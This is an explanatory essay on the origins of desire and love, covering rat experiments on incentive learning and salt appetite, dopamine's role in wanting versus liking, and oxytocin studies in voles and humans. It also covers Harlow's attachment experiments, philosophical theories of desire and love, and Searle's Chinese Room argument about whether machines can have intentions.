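In 1992 Bernard Balleine trained hungry rats to press a lever for food, then tested some of them when they were no longer hungry. Pressing produced no food during the test, and the full rats pressed as often as the hungry ones. According to Rigoli, they had only eaten that food while hungry, so they still valued it as a hungry rat would. When pressing brought food again, they learned that it was worth less to them when they were full, and they soon stopped.

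The same is true in reverse. Burton and Balleine report that rats trained when they were not hungry did not at first press more when they became hungry. They pressed more only after eating that particular food while hungry, so the bodily need alone did not determine what these rats worked for. Heyes and Dickinson described this incentive learning in thirsty rats, and experimenters have also found it with warmth and sexual rewards.

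Salt appetite seems to show the opposite. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) describes an experiment that Berridge and Mike Robinson published in 2013. A metal lever came out of the cage wall, and then water three times as salty as the sea flowed through a tube into the rat's mouth. The rats gaped and shook their heads at the taste, and they learned to shrink away from the lever. The researchers then gave them drugs that made their bodies lose sodium overnight. The rats had never been short of salt before, because laboratory food contains plenty of it. When the lever next appeared, they had not tasted salt since losing the sodium, but they jumped on the lever and licked and nibbled it as eagerly as if it had signalled sugar water.

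An earlier experiment from the same laboratory recorded neurons in the ventral pallidum, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in reward (Zhang, Berridge and colleagues, 2009, *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*). Rats first learned that one tone meant sugar, another very salty water, and a third nothing. Only the sugar tone made the neurons fire strongly. After the rats had lost sodium, and before they had tasted any salt in that state, the salt tone produced at least as much firing as the sugar tone. The neurons' response to the third tone did not rise.

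A neuron's firing rate cannot fall below zero, so these recordings do not show whether the rats had previously found the salt tone repellent or merely unimportant. The rats' behaviour with the lever is clearer, because they had been trying to get away from it.

These results are strong evidence that not all wants come from learning. The rats had learned that the lever went with salt, but they had also learned that salt was disgusting. They could not have known from anything they had learned that it would now be good. A defender of the origin claim might answer that evolution had trained the rats' ancestors, but if inheriting something counts as learning it, the claim is true of everything an animal does and is no longer informative about training.

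### Planned action and the pull of a cue

Balleine's rats had to press a lever because of what pressing would bring, whereas the rats that needed salt only had to react to a lever that appeared in front of them. Burton and Balleine think that different systems control these two behaviours. In planned action, an outcome gets its value from the animal's emotional response when it eats or drinks. Hunger changes that response, but the animal has to eat the food again before it can use the new value to decide what to do. A cue is connected more directly to hunger, thirst and other bodily states, so its attraction can change as soon as the state does.

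Berridge explains the salt experiment in a similar way. A rat guided only by its memories would remember that salt was disgusting and stay away from the lever. He suggests that people have the same two systems. Someone who is short of salt for the first time may feel slightly ill without craving it, because she has no memory of salt helping. Once she comes across salt, or something she associates with it, she can crave it intensely.

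This explanation fits both results, but the experiments differed in both the need they created and what the rats had to do. A stronger comparison would use one need and give the same rats both a cue and an action to perform. The two systems can also influence each other. Burton and Balleine mention experiments in which cues that had been paired with a salty drink while the animals were thirsty later made them work harder when they lacked sodium. So if a rat suddenly presses more, an experimenter has to check whether a cue in the cage is causing this before concluding that the rat has revised its plan.

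Burton and Balleine also say that habits, unlike planned actions, respond directly to changes in bodily need. This makes the effects of satiety in people harder to interpret. Someone who loses interest in snacks after a large meal may be acting on what she now wants, or her habit may simply have weakened.

### Wanting without liking

Berridge uses the term "incentive salience", or "wanting" in quotation marks, for the pull of a cue. He distinguishes it from ordinary wanting, which depends on what a person remembers and what she expects her actions to bring. Incentive salience usually comes in short bursts when a cue appears. If Ruth has planned to have coffee, the smell may make her desire more urgent. If she hasn't thought of coffee that day, the smell may still draw her to it.

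In the 1980s Berridge, like most researchers, believed that the brain's dopamine system produced pleasure. He tested this by watching rats' faces, because rats, much like human infants, lick their lips at a sweet taste and gape at a bitter one. Rats that had lost nearly all their dopamine no longer tried to eat, but they still reacted normally when someone put sugar in their mouths. Other rats ate far more when an electrode stimulated their dopamine system, but showed no extra signs of enjoying the food. In people, drugs that reduce the effect of dopamine lower how much they want a food or drug, but not how much they say they like it.

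Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly. Berridge reports that 15 per cent or more of the patients who take them begin to gamble, shop or pursue sex or hobbies compulsively. These patients do not seem to get more pleasure from the activities, and the compulsion typically declines when doctors reduce the dose. Similarly, drug addicts may crave a drug more and more while enjoying it less.

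Artificial stimulation of this kind may even lead to a plan. When doctors in Cologne first switched on an electrode in a man's nucleus accumbens, one of the main areas that receive dopamine, he remarked that he had never seen the city's cathedral and meant to go soon. He went the next day. He might have decided to go sightseeing anyway after coming through an operation, so his trip is weak evidence that the stimulation caused it. But if it did, the destination still came from what he knew about the city.

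*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (Verharen, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) shows that dopamine in the nucleus accumbens reflects the new value of salt to rats that have lost sodium, but that the rats do not need this dopamine to drink salt water. The researchers recorded dopamine neurons in six rats that heard a tone and then received either sugar water or salt water. Normally, the neurons' activity fell below its usual level when the rats tasted salt. After the rats had lost sodium, it rose higher for salt than for sugar. In a separate experiment, rats that needed salt still drank it eagerly when the researchers blocked dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens. Even when the researchers largely shut down that area, such rats licked at the salt water about 320 times in an hour and hardly touched plain water. These rats could taste the salt during the test, so they might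 still need dopamine for a cue alone to attract them.

Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, suggests that the brain may have separate systems for liking and wanting because they work at different speeds. The benefit of a meal comes when the gut digests it, long after the animal has found the food. If the brain waited for that result, it would be hard to tell which of the animal's actions had led to the food. A pleasant taste gives an immediate estimate of how good the food will be, and signals from the gut later confirm or correct it. In Dayan's simulations, an accurate early estimate made learning much faster. When something tastes sweet but contains no nourishment, he thinks that what the animal goes on to seek should depend on the signal from the gut, not the taste.

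### Adding a bodily state to a learned value

In the simplest version of Zhang and colleagues' model, leaving aside rewards further in the future, the pull of a cue is V × κ. V is the value the animal has learned for the cue, and κ represents the animal's present bodily state. κ is 1 if that state is the same as during training, more than 1 if the need has grown, and between 0 and 1 if it has shrunk. If a cue for sugar has a learned value of 1.3, its pull is 2.6 when κ is 2 and 0.13 when κ is 0.1, while the learned value stays at 1.3.

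This version cannot explain the salt experiment. If the lever has a learned value of −1.3 and the need for salt raises κ to 5, the pull becomes −6.5, and the rat should try even harder to get away. Because κ is always positive, multiplying by it cannot make something repellent attractive. For cases like this, Zhang and colleagues use a second version, in which the pull is V + log κ. With the natural logarithm, the pull is −1.3 + 1.61, or about 0.31, so the rat approaches. If κ were only 2, the pull would be −0.61, and the rat would still avoid the lever, but less strongly.

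They could have kept the multiplication and let κ be negative, but that would have reversed the order of the animal's preferences. The table shows this with illustrative values for three strengths of salt water.

| Cue for | Learned value | Multiplied by −1 | With log 5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly salty water | −0.3 | 0.3 | 1.31 |
| Salty water | −0.8 | 0.8 | 0.81 |
| Very salty water | −1.3 | 1.3 | 0.31 |

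Multiplying by −1 turns the solution the rat disliked most into its favourite. Adding the logarithm makes all three solutions attractive but keeps their order, which Zhang and colleagues think is closer to what usually happens.

The model's weakness is that the choice between its two versions depends on whether the value changed sign, and κ is inferred from the result instead of being measured separately. The formula therefore describes the reversal more than it predicts it. But the model does imply that a cue's pull can change before the animal has tasted anything in its new state. The lever experiment, published four years later, supported that claim.

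### What it is to desire something

These experiments measure several things that we might call desire, including pressing a lever, approaching a cue and learning from a reward. Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) argues that something is a desire because of its role in learning from reward. Desires also usually move people to act, and satisfying them usually brings pleasure, but Schroeder regards both as effects of desire.

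On this theory, the rats that Parkinson and colleagues studied desired the light, since getting the light taught them to press. They also desired it for itself, since it still worked as a reward when the food no longer appealed to them. Schroeder could tie all desires to learning and still accept that some are innate, because sweetness can drive a baby's learning even if she was born liking it.

One objection is that learning seems to be a result of desire, not desire itself. Suppose an illness destroyed a woman's ability to learn from reward but left everything else intact. When she was thirsty, she would still ask for water, think about it and feel relieved when she drank. It would be strange to say she no longer wanted water. Schroeder can reply that the science of desire may correct our first impressions, as chemistry corrected our first impressions of water. He can also reply that a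 case that never occurs is a poor test of what desire is in actual brains.

Berridge's work raises a different problem for Schroeder, who identifies the human learning signal with dopamine release. If dopamine also makes cues attractive without new learning, it has two roles, and we need a reason to think that learning is the one that makes something a desire. The rats that needed salt were attracted to the lever before they had received any salt to learn from. Schroeder could answer that salt had already become capable of rewarding them. The change in their dopamine neurons when they tasted it fits that answer, but does not show that learning matters more than attraction.

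The more popular theory is that a desire is a disposition to act. Galen Strawson challenged it by imagining creatures rooted to the ground that care intensely about the weather but have neither the ability nor the disposition to act. They still seem to want sunshine. Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on every radio he sees, though he does not want to hear anything and sees nothing good in the radios being on. It is hard to believe that he wants them on in any sense that could give him a reason to turn them on.

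Balleine's rats are also an awkward case for this theory. A rat that has just become hungry for the first time since its training does not press any harder, although earlier tests suggest that such rats know pressing brings food. The theory seems to imply that the rat does not yet want the food more than before. But if the rat would eat more of the food when it found some, then whether it wants the food more depends on which action we look at.

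Other philosophers hold that to desire something is for it to seem good. Anscombe remarked that if a man said he wanted a saucer of mud, we would ask what was desirable about it, and would not understand him if he had no answer. On this view, Quinn's man with the radios is missing any sense that turning them on would be good. Dennis Stampe compared desire to perception. A stick in water can look bent to someone who knows it is straight. In the same way, a cigarette can seem good to a smoker who judges that she would be better off without it.

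A patient whose medication drives him to gamble is harder for this theory to explain. He may expect no pleasure from gambling and see no point in it. If the only evidence that gambling still seems good to him is that he feels drawn to it, "seeming good" is just another name for the attraction. It is also unclear how anything could seem good to a rat or a newborn baby, unless feeling pleasure is enough.

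Suppose Ruth gave up coffee a month ago. She passes a café and the smell stops her for a moment, but she knows drinking coffee would leave her worse off, and she walks on. In Schroeder's theory, she still desires coffee if a cup would still reward her. If desire is a disposition to act, she desires coffee only if she would have gone in without her other reasons. If to desire something is for it to seem good, whether she desires coffee depends on how it strikes her as she stands there. None of these theories implies that she intended to drink it.

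## Hormones, attachment and love

Ruth loves her husband, Tom, and another man who was equally kind and funny would not replace him for her in the way that a fresh cup of coffee would replace a spilled one. People move house, change jobs and sit up all night for those they love, so many of their intentions come from love. Many people believe that love comes from hormones and has little to do with learning. If they are right, the origin claim is false for some of the things people care about most.

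A hormone is a chemical that some cells release, usually into the blood, and that changes what other cells do. It affects only cells with a matching receptor, a molecule that the hormone binds to. According to *Reunion with a peer partner reduces PVN oxytocin neuron immunoreactivity*, the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain, produces oxytocin and releases it into both the brain and the blood. *The Molecular Basis of Love* explains that oxytocin makes the womb contract during birth and releases milk afterwards, while the closely related vasopressin helps regulate the body's water. Testosterone comes mainly from the testicles, and in smaller amounts from the ovaries and adrenal glands, and it affects sexual desire. Dopamine, which popular articles often group with these hormones, mostly passes between nearby nerve cells when it acts in the brain, and does not travel there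 through the blood.

Oxytocin is the same chemical whether Ruth is hugging Tom or feeding a baby, so it cannot by itself determine whom she loves. It might affect how quickly and strongly she becomes attached, or how she treats everyone else.

### A choice between two voles

Prairie voles are small North American rodents whose mating pairs stay together and raise their young together. About 4 per cent of mammal species form lasting pairs, according to *Oxytocin receptor controls promiscuity and development in prairie voles* (Sharma, Berendzen and colleagues, 2025). To test whether a vole has bonded, experimenters first house it with a partner of the opposite sex for some hours or days. They then keep the partner in one chamber and a stranger in another, and let the vole move between them for about three hours. A bonded vole spends much more time huddled against its partner than against the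 stranger, which it may attack.

Early experiments suggested that oxytocin plays a large part in pair bonding in prairie voles. *Oxytocin administered centrally facilitates formation of a partner preference* (1994) describes an experiment in which researchers removed females' ovaries, then used small pumps to release oxytocin into their brains while they spent six hours with a male. *The prairie vole gut–brain–microbiota-axis* reports that oxytocin led such females to prefer the male to a stranger, and that a drug blocking the oxytocin receptor prevented this. Liu and Wang (2003) explain in *Nucleus accumbens oxytocin and dopamine interact to regulate pair bond formation* that the drug also stopped females from forming the preference that mating normally produces. In males, blocking a vasopressin receptor before mating prevented both the preference for the partner and the attacks on strangers.

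Dopamine can promote or prevent bonding. *Neural Processing of Facial Attractiveness and Romantic Love* describes an experiment on male prairie voles in which stimulating one type of dopamine receptor in the nucleus accumbens promoted a preference for the partner, while stimulating another type prevented it. After two weeks with a female, but not after one day, males had more receptors of the type that prevents bonding. This could help explain why a bonded male does not bond with the next female he meets.

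### Voles without oxytocin receptors

In *Oxytocin receptor is not required for social attachment in prairie voles*, Berendzen, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tested whether voles need oxytocin to bond. They edited the gene for the oxytocin receptor, bred three lines of voles with different mutations, and confirmed that the animals had no working receptors. After seven days with a normal partner, males and females from all three lines huddled with the partner more than with a stranger, much as normal voles did. Mothers without the receptor also nursed some of their pups until weaning, although fewer of their pups survived and the survivors weighed less. In mice, all the pups of such mothers die soon after birth.

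The result contradicts the drug studies only if the drugs acted solely on the oxytocin receptor. They may also have affected other receptors, and oxytocin itself can act through a vasopressin receptor. A vole that has lacked the oxytocin receptor since conception may also develop another way of bonding. Berendzen and colleagues looked for extra oxytocin or vasopressin in these voles and found none, but they could not rule out subtler compensation. Zoe Donaldson, who studies vole attachments at the University of Colorado Boulder, says in The Transmitter's *Oxytocin prompts prairie voles to oust outsiders, fortifying their friendships* that we should take findings from engineered animals "with a pinch of salt" because they lack the gene in every cell from the start. The experiment shows that a vole can bond without the receptor, but a normal adult vole may still rely on it.

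Sharma and colleagues tested whether voles without the receptor bond more slowly. Normal females prefer their partner after six hours together, and normal males after five days. Long, Hoglen and colleagues used the same periods while recording activity in the nucleus accumbens (*Loss of oxytocin receptor function disrupts neural signatures of pair bonding*, 2026). The table gives the results for voles without the receptor.

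| Study | Sex | Time with the partner | Which vole they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berendzen and colleagues | Both | 7 days | The partner |
| Sharma and colleagues | Females | 6 hours | Neither |
| Sharma and colleagues | Females | 1 day | The partner |
| Sharma and colleagues | Males | 5 days | Neither |
| Sharma and colleagues | Males | 7 days | The partner |
| Long and colleagues | Females | 6 hours | The partner |
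| Long and colleagues | Males | 5 days | 5 of 9 the partner, 3 the stranger |

The results for males suggest that the receptor speeds up bonding or makes it more reliable, since all ten normal males in Long and colleagues' study preferred their partner after five days. The results for females conflict, even though both studies came from the same laboratory and used the same line of voles. Females without the receptor spent more time than normal females huddling with strangers after six hours in Sharma and colleagues' study, but avoided strangers in Long and colleagues' study. The females in Long and colleagues' study had optical fibres in their brains, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference. Chance may explain some of it, since each group had only about ten animals.

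Long and colleagues also found that, among males lacking the receptor, a male's behaviour in his first half-hour with a female predicted whether he would prefer her five days later. That finding is based on about six animals, and they advise caution.

Oxytocin may matter more for friendship. In a 2025 study by Annaliese Beery's team at Berkeley, described in The Transmitter, female voles without the oxytocin receptor took longer than normal voles to befriend other females. In a larger group, they soon lost interest in their original companion. They pressed a lever to reach a stranger about as often as to reach their friend. Neuroscience News' *Friendship Chemistry* quotes Beery's conclusion that oxytocin has less to do with how social the voles are than with "who they are social with".

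### Learning who the partner is

To prefer its partner, a vole must be able to tell that animal from others. Its genes contain no information about which animal it will meet, so it has to learn its partner's smell. Oxytocin seems to help with this kind of learning in some animals. According to *A narrative review on oxytocin*, mice that cannot produce oxytocin fail to recognise their littermates even after repeated meetings, but they do recognise them when researchers give them the hormone. Bonding therefore depends on both hormones and learning.

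Living together also changes how rewarding the partner is. *Different roles of D1/D2 medium spiny neurons in the nucleus accumbens* reports that after male mandarin voles, a related species, had lived with a female for seven days and bonded with her, they released more dopamine when they sniffed her than when they sniffed a stranger. Long and colleagues found that activity in the nucleus accumbens when voles sniffed their partner's face or flank also rose after a few days together, whether or not the voles had oxytocin receptors.

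A partner might therefore be an acquired incentive, like the light that rats worked for after it had repeatedly come before sugar water. Warmth and sex would be rewarding from the start, and the partner's smell would become rewarding by association with them. This probably explains part of the bond. But bonded voles often drive away strangers that could provide the same warmth and sex, whereas rats that have learned to value one light do not attack other lights. Voles seem to inherit a readiness to become attached to one animal and then learn which one.

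Komatsu, Black and colleagues (2026), in *Acute partner loss enhances social motivation and nucleus accumbens dopamine release*, found that voles separated from a bonded partner became more motivated to be social and released more dopamine. They compare this to how a body corrects a shortage. The comparison fits loneliness better than grief, because many different foods can satisfy hunger, while a widow may find that no amount of other company helps.

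### Hormones in human relationships

In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that a nasal spray containing oxytocin made men more trusting. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game they used. An investor decides how much money to send to a stranger, the experimenter triples it, and the stranger decides how much to send back. About 45 per cent of investors who inhaled oxytocin sent all they could, compared with 21 per cent of those who inhaled a placebo.

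Other researchers have mostly failed to repeat this result. *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* describes a 2015 review that counted six failed replications. The senior member of Kosfeld's team then helped to plan a large replication, with the method registered in advance. In 2020 the replication team reported that they could no longer endorse the general claim that oxytocin increases trust. In another well-known study, researchers claimed that the spray helps people recognise emotions from photographs of faces. The 30 participants identified about 27 out of 36 correctly after oxytocin and 26 after a placebo.

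In a different test of trust, people put confidential information in an envelope, and researchers recorded how far they left it open. An earlier experiment had found a very large effect of oxytocin, but Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues (2015), in *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust*, found no significant effect in two attempts. Their results rule out a large effect but not a small one. Christensen, Shiyanov and colleagues (2014), in *Lack of Association between Human Plasma Oxytocin and Interpersonal Trust*, took twelve blood samples from each of 82 people during a game that required trust, and found no significant relation between their natural oxytocin levels and how they played.

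These failures are evidence against calling oxytocin a trust hormone, but they are weak evidence about love. The vole researchers put oxytocin directly into the brain, and it is unclear how much of a nasal spray gets there. Trusting a stranger with a small sum of money is also very different from being attached to a spouse.

*Genetic Predisposition and Infidelity* describes a study of a variant near the gene for a vasopressin receptor in 552 pairs of Swedish twins and their spouses. Men with at least one copy of the variant scored 0.27 of a standard deviation lower on a scale of bonding with their partner than men without it. If scores follow a bell curve, the average carrier scored lower than about 61 per cent of the men without the variant. Among men with two copies, 34 per cent reported a marital crisis in the past year, compared with 15 per cent of those with none. The researchers found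 no association in women. Many links between single genes and complicated behaviour have disappeared in larger studies, so this one needs repeating in other groups of men.

The evidence that testosterone affects sexual desire is much better. In 2019 Rakibul Islam and colleagues combined 36 trials in which women received testosterone or a comparison treatment. In postmenopausal women, testosterone raised desire by 0.36 of a standard deviation, so the average treated woman reported more desire than about 64 per cent of women in the comparison groups. *Testosterone therapy for women with low sexual desire* (2019), a statement by a Brazilian medical society, describes the effect as small and notes that data on long-term safety are lacking.

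Removing the hormone has a clearer effect. In 2013 Joel Finkelstein and colleagues gave healthy men aged 20 to 50 a drug that shut down their own production of testosterone. For 16 weeks the men used a gel containing either one of four doses of testosterone or none. The less testosterone they received, the more their sexual desire fell. Other men also took a drug that stops the body from turning testosterone into oestrogen, and their results suggest that a lack of oestrogen caused part of the fall.

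Men who take similar drugs for prostate cancer usually lose much of their interest in sex, yet many remain devoted to their wives, which suggests that love is not just sexual desire. Some couples also stop hugging and kissing, perhaps because they had come to treat these as the start of sex. The evidence about affection comes largely from questionnaires and interviews with patients, who are also coping with cancer, so it cannot isolate the effects of the hormones.

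Brain scans link love to reward. In 2005 Arthur Aron and colleagues scanned 17 people who said they had recently fallen intensely in love. An area that supplies much of the brain's dopamine was more active when they looked at a picture of the person they loved than at one of someone else they knew. Bianca Acevedo and colleagues later found similar activity in 17 people who had been married for 21 years on average and said they were still intensely in love. The same area responds to food and money, so a scan alone cannot show that someone is in love. Activity there may not mean that the person is enjoying the picture either, because dopamine can produce "wanting" without liking.

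People in relationships also tend to rate their partner as more attractive than other people do, and to pay less attention to other potential partners, according to *Neural Processing of Facial Attractiveness and Romantic Love*. This looks like a mild form of the vole's rejection of strangers. But people can also turn away from someone attractive because they have decided to be faithful. That decision is an intention in Bratman's sense, and it might last through a week in which they feel little love.

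### Mothers made of wire and cloth

A person's first attachment is usually to whoever looks after her as a baby. In the 1950s many psychologists explained this attachment by feeding. They thought a baby is born wanting food but not her mother, and learns to want her mother because her mother appears whenever her hunger goes away. This makes the mother an acquired incentive. Radetzki (2018), in *Harlow's Famous Monkey Study*, says this theory treated love as the child's need to reduce its primary drives.

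In *The Nature of Love*, the American psychologist Harry Harlow (1958) complains that psychologists had neglected love, going no further than simple observation, and that poets and novelists had written about it better. He gave newborn rhesus monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and the other covered in soft cloth. Half the monkeys got their milk from the wire mother and half from the cloth one.

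*Affectional responses in the infant monkey* (Harlow and Zimmerman, 1959) reports that over 165 days infant monkeys clearly preferred the cloth mother, whether she or the wire mother fed them. If feeding had created the attachment, the monkeys fed by the wire mother should have grown fonder of her over time, but they did not. *Love in Infant Monkeys* (Harlow, 1959) describes how infants frightened by a mechanical teddy bear that marched towards them beating a drum overwhelmingly ran to the cloth mother, whichever mother had fed them. This preference became stronger as they got older.

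The two mothers also had different heads, so the cloth may not explain all of the difference. Touch may also matter less to human babies, who cannot cling to their mothers as they move about, as baby monkeys do. Still, the experiment is very hard to reconcile with the feeding theory. It is less of a problem for learning theories in general, because softness could be rewarding from birth and the infant could learn to love whatever provides it. In this revised theory, love is not built out of hunger, but the infant still has to learn which mother is which.

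The British psychiatrist John Bowlby was arguing against the feeding theory at about the same time, and took Harlow's results as support. He proposed in 1958 that babies are born with several responses that keep their mother close, such as crying, clinging, smiling and following, and that these become focused on one person during the first year. He pointed to newly hatched geese, which follow the first moving thing they see even if it never feeds them. He later argued that staying close had protected infants from predators, so evolution would have favoured wanting the mother for her own sake.

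Bowlby also thought that attachment becomes goal-directed. A toddler who wants to be near her mother may crawl after her, call out or bang on a closed door, and she stops when her mother picks her up. She changes what she does until she gets what she wants, and a fixed response to a cue would not adjust in this way. If Bowlby is right, the toddler inherits the want to be close to someone and learns who that person is, and her behaviour shows some of the flexibility that the mechanism claim would rule out.

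Harlow seriously harmed his monkeys to get these findings. He took them from their mothers at birth, as New World Encyclopedia's *Harry Harlow* recounts, and many monkeys raised this way grew up unable to mate or get along with others. Some of the females who did have young ignored or attacked them. In later experiments he kept infants completely alone for as long as a year. His defenders say the work helped change how hospitals and orphanages treated children. But Bowlby and others had already gathered evidence from children separated from their parents, so it is doubtful that isolating monkeys was necessary to make the case. The experiments are also hard to defend because, if a monkey's attachment is similar enough to a child's to teach us about love, its suffering was probably similar too.

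### Why Ruth would refuse a copy

Even if we knew about every hormone and every pleasant evening that had led Ruth to become attached to Tom, we could still ask whether she loves him and why nobody else would do. If she loves him because he is kind and funny, she seems to have equal reason to love anyone who is equally kind and funny. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Love* describes a person loved only for being of a certain type as "fungible", or replaceable by another of the same type. It contrasts this with love whose justification depends on the loved one being that particular person.

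A vole also refuses a substitute, because it huddles with its partner rather than with a stranger that is just as warm. But it presumably recognises its partner largely by smell, and nobody has shown that it would object to a stranger that smelled exactly the same. Ruth would object to a perfect copy of Tom. If someone swapped them overnight, she might not notice for years, but when she found out, she would want to know what had happened to Tom.

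Harry Frankfurt thought that love is a way of caring about someone. Ruth loves Tom, so she wants him to do well for his own sake, treats his interests as hers, and can't stop caring just by deciding to. In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt argued that love need not come from noticing how valuable someone is. He said that his own children were valuable to him because he loved them, rather than the reverse. Love also creates reasons. If Tom falls ill, his need for help is enough reason for Ruth to cancel a trip she was looking forward to, and she may not be able to bring herself to leave him. So love gives her ends, and she makes plans to achieve them.

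Frankfurt puts no restriction on where caring comes from, so Ruth's could come entirely from hormones and learning. But being unable to stop is not enough to count as caring. A patient whose medication makes him gamble can't easily stop either, but he may wish he had no desire to gamble, whereas Ruth wants to go on caring about Tom. A vole's bond would probably not count as caring, because there is no sign that voles have any attitude towards their own attachments.

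On this view, Ruth refuses the copy because making it happy does nothing for Tom. That explains her refusal once she loves Tom, but not why she should go on caring about him instead of switching to the copy. Frankfurt would answer that love needs no such justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a different worry, that concern for someone's own sake seems too impersonal to explain love, because a person can care about her dog in exactly the same way. It notes that philosophers more often appeal to some kind of identification with the beloved. Frankfurt's requirement that Ruth treat Tom's interests as her own is of this kind, although many people also treat their dogs' interests as their own.

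David Velleman, who treats intention as a kind of expectation, argues in "Love as a Moral Emotion" (1999) that love is a way of appreciating someone's value as a person, which includes being able to reason and to care about things. He denies that love is a desire or a drive, because people can love a relative whose company they cannot stand. Appreciating someone in this way breaks down the defences that normally keep other people from affecting us deeply. Hormones or long familiarity might help to lower Ruth's defences, but on this view her attachment is not love unless it involves seeing Tom's value. The view also implies that the monkeys that clung to a cloth mother did not love her, and that newborn babies do not love their parents. The claim about babies is harder to accept if their attachment gradually grows into love.

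Velleman borrows Immanuel Kant's distinction between things that have a price, which we can exchange for something equivalent, and persons, who have a dignity that rules out such exchanges. Ruth would fail to appreciate Tom's value if she regarded an equally good man as a replacement. But everyone has this value, including the copy, so it is unclear why she loves Tom and not everybody. Velleman replies that we can see a person's value only through how he looks, speaks and acts, and that few people make us see it. Since the copy looks and speaks just like Tom, he would presumably make Ruth see his value too. Velleman could accept that Ruth might come to love the copy and still insist that this would not make up for losing Tom.

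Niko Kolodny's answer, in "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003), depends on the past that Ruth and Tom share. Ruth values their marriage for its own sake and sees it as a reason to care about Tom in particular. The copy may seem to remember their wedding, but he was not there. Kolodny's view explains better than Frankfurt's or Velleman's why being exactly like Tom doesn't give Ruth the same reason to care about the copy. It also explains why she can go on loving Tom after he has become less funny.

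A learned attachment can easily count as love on Kolodny's account, as long as the lover sees the relationship as a reason. A vole's behaviour depends on the days it has spent with its partner, but it probably does not regard those days as a reason for anything. The account has more trouble with a man who falls in love with a colleague who hardly knows his name. He has no relationship with her to value, so Kolodny has to say that the man is infatuated, or that he only hopes for a relationship in which he could love her. Another objection is that Ruth loves Tom, not their marriage. Kolodny can reply that valuing a friendship or a marriage includes valuing the other person in it.

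Carrie Jenkins, in *What Love Is* (2017), argues that romantic love is both biological and social. Ancient biological machinery, including the brain systems that hormones affect, plays a role defined by modern society. That role, which might include forming a couple and setting up a home together, changes much faster than the biology. Ruth's attachment could depend on hormones and still be romantic love, because it plays this role in her life. A vole's attachment has some of the biology but no such society. A person who learned to play the role without any of the usual biology would lack half of what Jenkins thinks romantic love is.

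Jenkins' theory does less to explain why Ruth would refuse the copy, since someone else can fill the same role. Her refusal might come from the biology of attachment to one individual, or from the social expectation that a wife will be loyal to one man, which Jenkins thinks a society could change. But Ruth's body might respond to the copy as it did to Tom, and if nobody else knew about the switch, nobody would expect her to turn him away. She could still object that he is not the man she married, but for that she needs a reason like Kolodny's.

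## Arguments that a machine without a body or drives cannot have intentions

Hunger, hormones and attachment shape much of what people intend, but something without them might still have intentions, just as bats fly without the feathers that birds need. Someone who denies on these grounds that machines can have intentions has to say what a body or a drive contributes that a machine couldn't get another way. The best-known argument against machine intentions applies to all computer programs, even those that run in something with a body.

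### Searle's room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. If a story said that a man was served a burnt hamburger and stormed out of the restaurant without paying, a program could answer that he had not eaten it, although the story didn't mention this. Some researchers claimed that such programs literally understood the stories. Searle (1980) disputed this in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* by imagining himself locked in a room.

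Searle imagines that he is in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols by shape and choosing which ones to hand back. He doesn't know that the batches contain background information, a story and some questions, or that he is handing back answers as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, and he understands none of the Chinese.

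1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shapes alone.
2. A person could follow any such rules for Chinese without understanding Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough by itself to give anything states that are about something.
4. An intention is about what its owner means to do.
5. So running a program is never enough by itself to give anything intentions.

The argument covers language models too, because a person with enough time and paper could do their arithmetic by hand. Its weak point is the step from the second premise to the third, because something other than the man in the room might understand Chinese. According to the systems reply, he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules and the stored symbols, and the whole system understands. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room.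 He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a better version of the reply, which David Cole and others have defended. Suppose people ask in Chinese how tall the speaker is and what he had for breakfast. The program determines the answers, which would not describe Searle. If anyone understands these questions, it is a second mind with its own memories and opinions, so Searle's failure to understand them is not evidence about whether that mind does. The physicist Roger Penrose finds it very implausible that a person's actions could produce understanding without affecting his own consciousness. But something like this may happen in split-brain patients. In the patient P.S., the half of the brain that spoke did not know the other half had seen snow, although both halves were living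 tissue.

This reply doesn't show that there is a second mind, and Searle is right that good answers alone don't prove there is one. But his own experience in the room can't rule one out, so he has not established the third step.

According to the robot reply, a computer in a room understands nothing, but it could if it had a camera, arms and legs. Searle disagrees, and imagines himself doing the computer's work inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands out move the robot's arm, but he doesn't know this. He does not intend to move the arm, and in his view neither does the robot. The objection about a second mind also applies here. If Searle is right, though, giving a programmed computer a body is not enough to give it intentions.

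Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards brains as machines. He says that something made of different materials could have intentionality if it had the same causal powers as a brain, but that a program does not supply those powers. In his view, a computer simulation of love or pain no more produces the real thing than a simulated rainstorm leaves us drenched. A contributor to the online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* objects that a simulated calculator really adds. If planning is more like adding than like raining, a simulated planner really plans. Searle would answer that a calculator does not understand that "4" means four, which returns the dispute to the question of where intentionality comes from.

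John Searle compares intentionality to milk, which a body makes through its particular chemistry. But nobody can test for intentionality the way we can test whether a liquid is milk, so we don't know what to look for when he tells us to look for the causal powers of a brain.

### Functions that come from a history

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the American philosopher Ruth Garrett Millikan used history to explain how mental states can be about things. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping by earlier hearts helped animals survive and have offspring with hearts. A diseased heart still has this function even when it can no longer pump. On Millikan's view, brain states have functions in the same way, and what they are about depends on those functions.

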